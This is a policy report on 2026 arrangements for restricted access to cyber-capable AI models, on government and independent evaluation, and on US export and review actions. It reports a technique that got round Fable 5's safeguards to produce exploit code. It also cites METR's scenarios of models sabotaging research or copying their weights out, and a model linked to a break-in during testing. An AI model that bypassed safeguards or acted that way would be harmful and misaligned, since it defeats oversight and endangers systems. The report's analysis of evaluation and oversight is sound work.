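OpenAI started earlier and soon let in more people. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), from February 5, announced a pilot in which users who verified their identity would get fewer interruptions from safeguards, with an invitation-only level for teams that needed more access. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered users at the highest levels GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work. Glasswing had about 50 members at the time.

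In August OpenAI divided access into two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general-purpose model, then GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completes requests for advanced and sensitive work, such as bypassing a login.

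| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to change the weights to overcome these refusals, whereas Anthropic describes Mythos and Fable as one underlying model. The specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse at finding flaws and reporting them clearly. Much of the benefit to Red members seems to come from the model refusing less often.

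OpenAI's next model was Astra. The company had slowed its release in August because the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, confirmed that the model had reached that level.

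OpenAI released Astra to the public but kept its most advanced cyber features for what Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) calls a small group of testers and Fortune (2026) calls a handful of partners. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, that OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks, and that Daybreak members were to get more later. So OpenAI apparently withheld some of Astra's abilities for a time even from security professionals it had already approved. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic's November comparison includes a score for a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so a specialist version evidently existed by then.

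OpenAI has separate programs for biology. One, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for legitimate biological work. The other offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models, at two levels. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery level provides an older model, under stricter monitoring, for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research level is for frontier biology, and a limited set of its members can use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Approved organisations may use the models only for internal work. University labs in the United States apply through their own route, which is closed to foreign universities.

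Anthropic has a comparable Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work does not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a company that needs access for both kinds of work has to go through two reviews.

### How vetting works

Anthropic chose which partners got early access to Mythos Preview. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the highest level.

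| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

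Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, and all applicants describe their security work. Organisations must also attest that they protect accounts with more than a password and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

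Applicants for Red Team Access must also show competence. A testing firm can do this with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply evidence of recent client work. These requirements are a reasonable way to keep out criminals posing as consultants, but they also exclude some honest newcomers. Applicants vouch for their own security controls, at least at first.

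Once a team has access, Anthropic keeps records of the team's use, as it does for other users of its strongest models, and by default people review the activity that automated systems flag. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users, and since September 1 it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. In its Trusted Access for Cyber contract, OpenAI forbids customers to share or resell access without its written consent. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately, and most must cover the cost of third-party claims that arise when someone uses their access in breach of the terms.

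Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access at their own discretion. Anthropic's terms tie this to activity that violates its policies, while OpenAI's broader terms allow it to suspend a customer without a refund when it considers this necessary to protect its services or business. An organisation that uses Claude through Anthropic's developer console and exceeds its user limit loses the program's access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Anyone Anthropic turns down can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

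### Does the head start work?

The argument for restricting access is that it gives the organisations that maintain important software time to find and repair flaws with a powerful model before attackers have anything as good. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Early access is useful only if defenders can find a large share of the flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes within that time.

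The search for flaws went very well. Repairs have gone better where a company controls its own code. After a month of Glasswing, Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Fixes to open-source software have come much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and by May 22 the model had flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real but rated only 1,094 high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

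The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the low number of patches and to how little detail Anthropic had released. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers didn't need Mythos to find the flaws, and the head start was smaller than Anthropic believed. Mozilla's experience is evidence against his view, since it found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox.

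May was early to judge, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the later figures are not much more encouraging. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings almost five months into the project, fewer than a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, but the figures he compares are Anthropic's own. They appear to cover only the open-source scanning, not the flaws partners fixed in their own products.

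Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers, so defenders lose their head start when a flaw sits in a queue for months.

OpenAI's figures suggest that more help with repairs leads to more fixes. In its Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the findings and prepare fixes before maintainers see them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the project had identified 1,885 issues in 65 codebases, and maintainers had accepted 458 patches, about a quarter of that number, although OpenAI and Anthropic may count findings differently. In August Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to speed up patching.

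A second objection is that the head start went to large American companies, which made up all the launch partners Anthropic named except the Linux Foundation. But their size is partly a reason to choose them, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs its software, everyone who uses it benefits, including competitors. Similarly, a bank that patches its systems takes little away from other banks.

Early access is harder to justify for security vendors. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell protection against attacks, and a better model can improve what they sell. Axios described access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent and data. In August Anthropic said it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products. Other vendors could register their interest, but they would start months behind. The need to stay ahead of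 attackers doesn't explain why one vendor should get the model before another that is equally trustworthy.

Anthropic can reply that it widened access as quickly as it safely could. The Linux Foundation was a partner from the first day, and open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate program. Foreign organisations joined in larger numbers in June, eight weeks after the launch. Since October, individual researchers and maintainers have been able to apply for a Mythos model at the lowest level of the verification program. OpenAI has gone further on price by offering $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

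This answers much of the complaint about permanent exclusion, but not the complaint about who gets access first. An independent researcher without an invitation waited six months for something the launch partners had in April, and got it at an access level that excludes developing attack code. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

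## Government and independent evaluators

Evaluators test what a frontier model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Some are government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are independent, such as METR. They often get access to a model before the public does, sometimes in a version with fewer safeguards than any customer gets.

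### What evaluators do with a model

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for RUSI, describes four kinds of test. Dangerous capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Propensity tests look for bad behaviour that nobody requested, such as deception or sabotage. In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get past the model's protections. Uplift studies examine how much a model would help a malicious person with a harmful task in real life.

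Evaluators need different versions of a model to test its capabilities and its safeguards. Capability tests work best with the safeguards off, because a refusal to write an attack reveals little about whether the model could write one. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the version that customers will use.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts between developers and evaluators set limits on testing. Developers would limit access to the agreed test, log each session and have access expire automatically. Evaluators would agree not to collect outputs for distillation, and would report any dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours. In practice, developers and evaluators negotiate terms case by case, and evaluators usually have no power to stop a release.

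### The US agreements, 2024 to 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

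Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST describes in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, the earlier partnerships also had new terms to match Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

By 2026, the emphasis had moved from safety research to national security. One stated purpose of the 2026 agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British institute.

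CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests of models already on sale, so it does not show how often the government tested a model before its public release. NIST's announcements set no minimum number of days between access and launch, so a developer could keep to the agreement and still leave CAISI very little time.

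In one published evaluation, CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other language models. It used nine public benchmarks, in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics, and an internal test of moving software tools from one programming language to another, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

Much of this work is no longer public. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems perform. Congress had started asking why in August. The centre still publishes general guidance on how to run tests, and NIST is taking comments on a draft about uplift studies until February 22, 2027.

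By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains the industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

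It would benefit from the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's and a tenth of what Anthropic committed in usage credits for Project Glasswing. It has also had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor held the job for only days.

The rules for testing, like the results, are hard for outsiders to see. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the framework.

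### Voluntary access in Britain, legal powers in the EU

The UK set up its institute in 2023. Leading developers voluntarily let it test models before release, and it assessed 30 models in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. The institute publishes some of its findings, including a December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, and gives developers findings about their own models. In June 2026 it tested Fable 5's safeguards, so those had to be on. It is less clear how often developers remove safeguards for the institute, or whether it tests models in classified settings as CAISI can.

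In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

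Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The British government therefore could not test a model that some American companies were using for their own security work. By September 25, Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

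The Trump administration soon reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with the institute before release, the Telegraph reported on October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Still, the episode showed that Britain has little control over its own access. The institute had the money and expertise to test Mythos 5.1 but lost access because of a request from the US government to an American company.

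Developers can decline to work with CAISI or the British institute, but they cannot simply refuse the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Office can demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, as RUSI explains. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf.

These powers let the AI Office investigate, but they don't give it a standing right to preview each new model. It may therefore get access later than CAISI, even though its legal position is much stronger. RUSI contrasts the published law behind the EU's access with the classified threshold in the US executive order of June 2026, which determines which models qualify for a government preview. A European developer can read the grounds on which the AI Office may ask for its model.

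RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that shows CAISI a dangerous flaw may get help fixing it, but the AI Office could use the same flaw as evidence against the company. Companies may therefore be more candid under a voluntary agreement than under legal compulsion, at least while relations are good. When relations are bad, they may give a voluntary evaluator nothing. It is unclear what an American developer would do if the AI Office demanded a model that the US government had asked the developer to withhold.

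The articles allow the AI Office to evaluate a model, but it is harder to predict how much of an evaluation the public would see and whether any of the work would be classified.

### Independent evaluators and what they can see

Independent evaluators mostly depend on contracts with developers. METR tests how well models carry out long, general tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Some developers give outside evaluators almost no access to unreleased models. Developers may also control what evaluators publish, as Anthropic could when METR reviewed the company's *Risk Report*.

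In the EU, developers that sign a code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including model versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. RUSI adds that some independent evaluators now work more closely with national security bodies, so an evaluator can be independent of the developer and still have ties to the state.

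Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale from earlier research to make these arrangements easier to compare. At AL1 (black-box access), an evaluator can send requests and read the answers but cannot see how the model works. AL2 (grey-box access) adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible words, and may allow fine-tuning. At AL3 (white-box access), an evaluator can inspect the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

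More access usually means a better evaluation. An evaluator limited to AL1 can try only so many requests and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. But deeper access also means that a thief could steal more or a careless evaluator could leak more. The study's access–risk matrix rates each combination of access and danger as low, medium or high. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

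| What the evaluator can use | Level | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | AL1–AL2 | Getting past safeguards |
| Model internals, read only | AL2–AL3 | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with power to change them | AL2–AL3 | Tampering, getting past safeguards, use in real attacks, access that outlasts the test |
| Settings and standing instructions | AL1–AL2 | None |
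| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen login details, access that outlasts the test |

In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The full model, including the weights, soon leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not take it back.

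Even AL1 carries some risk, because someone can distil a model from its answers alone. Hurel and colleagues therefore want security controls at every level, especially for login details and ending access on time. Many of these controls, such as hardware security keys and automatic expiry, are ordinary cybersecurity practice, so cost is a weak excuse for refusing evaluators altogether.

The scale measures how much access an evaluator has to a model's internals, not how far safeguards restrict the model's responses. Someone who can only send requests to a model without safeguards may be able to do more harm with it than someone who can study but not change the internals of a filtered version. Judging the risk of a test therefore requires knowing both the access level and which safeguards are in place.

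The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, known incidents and contributions from 39 specialists. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how people see the risks of outside access. The study leaves out government evaluators. Its categories apply to them reasonably well, because government laboratories can also lose passwords, but a state may have its own reasons to keep using a model after a test.

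### Does testing before release come too late?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can do harm while only its developer has it, so testing just before launch may come too late. It compares such tests to crash tests, which work for cars because a car mostly endangers people once customers drive it.

METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Someone could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model, or a few of them could secretly decide how to use something that affects everyone. The model could pursue aims its developer never intended, possibly during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. If staff start using the model before it is tested, the test cannot prevent harm they have already done with it.

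Testing is an especially weak safeguard against theft. A company can stop its staff from using a dangerous model, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist.

METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, public policies on these risks and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wanted to keep testing before release, which can still prevent harm by customers.

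Testing much earlier has practical drawbacks. An unfinished model changes with further training, so test results may be out of date by the time staff start using it. Developers also train more experimental versions than outside evaluators could examine. Sending an unfinished model to outsiders creates another opportunity for theft, one of the dangers METR wanted to reduce. METR accepts that openness can conflict with security and that secrecy about a model offers some protection.

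These objections are good reasons for developers to run the earliest tests themselves, but not for waiting until launch to involve outsiders. Outsiders could check a developer's tests and records without receiving every version of the model, much as METR did in 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about internal risks.

Events since then have mostly supported METR's position. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a test timed to its launch would have come too late. But testing earlier would not have been enough, because the harm happened during a test, so containment during testing is as important as timing.

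Companies have changed more than governments have. OpenAI's review before staff use and Anthropic's reporting on unreleased models both partly meet METR's requests. CAISI has tested unreleased models too, but the access described in NIST's announcements is still tied to public release and includes no right to test models before staff start using them. On October 9, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. CAISI has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Both steps cover activity inside a company before launch, though developers can report an incident only after it has happened.

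### When intelligence agencies help with the testing

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, has a formal role in the centre's testing. In November 2024 the centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce called TRAINS to test AI models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA among its first members, along with the Pentagon's digital and AI office, ten national laboratories, and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

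The members develop tests together, assess risks and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which they attack a model or use it as an attacker would. So NSA staff may well test a model in a classified facility, with its safeguards removed, before the public gets it. NIST announced each of these arrangements separately, and its announcements do not show that all of them applied to any one model, or which agency's staff ran which test.

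There is no public evidence that the NSA uses this route to run operations. The government has not disclosed the terms of its agreements with developers, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The public therefore does not know whether an agency must give up access when a test ends, whether it may keep the model's output, or whether it must tell software makers about flaws the model finds in their software.

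Those terms matter more than who runs the test. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system in eight attempts out of ten, the NSA learns something about the threat but gets nothing it could use in an attack. If the model instead finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes a working attack, the agency could use that attack against a target the same day. An agency that keeps the attack has had operational access, as has a commercial tester that keeps its results. Testing on practice systems with planted flaws would mostly avoid the problem.

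The White House's explanation for its September request suggests that the government wants early access for more than evaluation results. If agencies use new models to find and repair holes in government networks before anyone else gets the models, that would be operational access for defence, and agencies would benefit in much the same way as Glasswing's partners. But the official may have meant only that agencies should learn what a model can do and prepare for it, which is the purpose of evaluation.

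Intelligence agencies can also get models through their own contracts, so they do not need to disguise operations as tests. However, a test might give them an earlier version with fewer safeguards. Public evidence shows that the NSA takes part in evaluations. It may also use models from those evaluations in its operations, but the public evidence does not establish this. Publishing the rules on keeping outputs and reporting flaws would settle much of the question without revealing test results.

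## Governments that decide who else gets access

A government that chooses a model's users decides who else benefits from the model and who has to wait. Testing a model doesn't give a government this power. CAISI, for example, can find that a model writes working cyberattacks and still have no say in which banks or software companies get it. Until the summer of 2026, American developers chose who got access themselves, as Anthropic did when it picked the members of Project Glasswing. In June the US government began to take part in those decisions, and for a few weeks both Anthropic and OpenAI kept their newest models from the public at its order or request.

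### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It deals mostly with ordinary cyber defence, such as protecting federal networks and hiring security specialists. Section 3 covers new AI models and introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold.

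That threshold is secret. Under the order, several agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers learn about the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the choice of the NSA significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI.

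A developer that joins the program can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release instead. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. A&O Shearman, another law firm, describes the shorter period as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation within the administration.

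Beyond testing, the order lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government. A separate section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

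Section 3 ends with a clause providing that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. A company can't sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

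### The directive of June 12

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, export controls. These restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, including those already in the country. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

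The directive did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the administration also cited a broader worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse powerful AI.

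The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable. If those results are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have contradicted it.

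Access returned in two stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would get the model, including many of the Fortune 500, and Fortune (2026) reported that federal agencies were among them. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's remaining American and foreign members.

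The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users. Officials can check 100 organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had made Fable available to.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed an export licence after it agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its models and safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

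Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. But the company made them while officials controlled whether it could sell its best model, so they are weak evidence of what it would have offered voluntarily.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law, but that the June 12 directive did not meet this standard.

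### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI faced restrictions on GPT-5.6 before its launch. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. The limit applied to the flagship version, Sol, and to two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna.

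Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), uses more delicate wording, describing the customers as partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government".

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. This amounts to government approval only if the feedback could keep a company out. It probably could, since OpenAI was surprised by how severe the restrictions were.

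OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

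### A framework finished but not published

The events of June happened before the executive order's process existed. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the final version with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia.

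The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework, and companies outside the meetings did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nolan (2026) gives the fullest public account of the framework's contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, drawing on anonymous sources and earlier press reports.

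| Subject | Reported terms | Still unclear in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks | What "state of the art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Timing | Up to 30 days with a model that is nearly ready to launch | What happens if the review raises concerns |
| Reviewers | Officials from various parts of the administration | Who has the final word |
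| Security | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on the developer's own staff | How strict the limits on staff are |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who they are, how they qualify and whether foreign governments can |

The limits on staff would interrupt their head start but not eliminate it, because employees will often have used a model for weeks before it is nearly ready to launch. The order also ties the preview to a planned release, so a model with no release date, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might never enter the process.

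Open models appear to be exempt from the White House's vetting plan, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the testing program.

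Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who has read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

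### The trusted-partner list and Gold Eagle

Companies want to be trusted partners even though they don't know how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after designations in corporate America.

The best evidence of who is on the list is the two groups that the government approved on June 26: the 100 or more organisations given access to Mythos 5 and the 20 or so companies given access to GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether either group carried over into the permanent program. The government's role is clearer in Anthropic's own program, where the company and US officials openly review applications for the highest level of access together.

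Some reports connect the list with Gold Eagle, a program the White House announced on July 14. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces the program to Section 2(d) of the executive order, which called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the Pentagon) run it with industry partners. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, identifies the most urgent, reduces duplicate scanning and tells defenders what to fix. That could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Glasswing produced. The announcement does not mention approving anyone's access to a model.

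CNBC gave a very different account a few days later. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was now dictating who could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those approvals.

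A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This doesn't quite contradict CNBC's reporting, because a government can let the developer set the release date and still choose who is on the partner list.

The claim about partner lists is plausible, since the order provides for joint selection and OpenAI had described something similar in June. There is much less evidence that Gold Eagle is involved in the selection. The order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in separate sections, but the same agencies work on both, and an anonymous source could easily have conflated the two.

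### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed case against the arrangement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics on the right agree with much of its argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto system of involuntary licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has described an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules.

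From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed an export licence to let any foreigner use its two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In practice, no customer could use Mythos 5 until a partial approval on June 26, or Fable 5 until July 1.

OpenAI's case is less clear, because the company followed a request rather than a legal order. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and that the export controls are an implicit threat to every developer. That argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. Even without that threat, OpenAI would probably have accepted some kind of preview, but perhaps not one in which officials cleared every customer.

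Releases since July weaken the case for calling this system licensing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable in September and November. Because the system allowed all of these releases, it looks more like one that delays releases and attaches conditions than one that forbids them, though outsiders can't tell what the conditions were.

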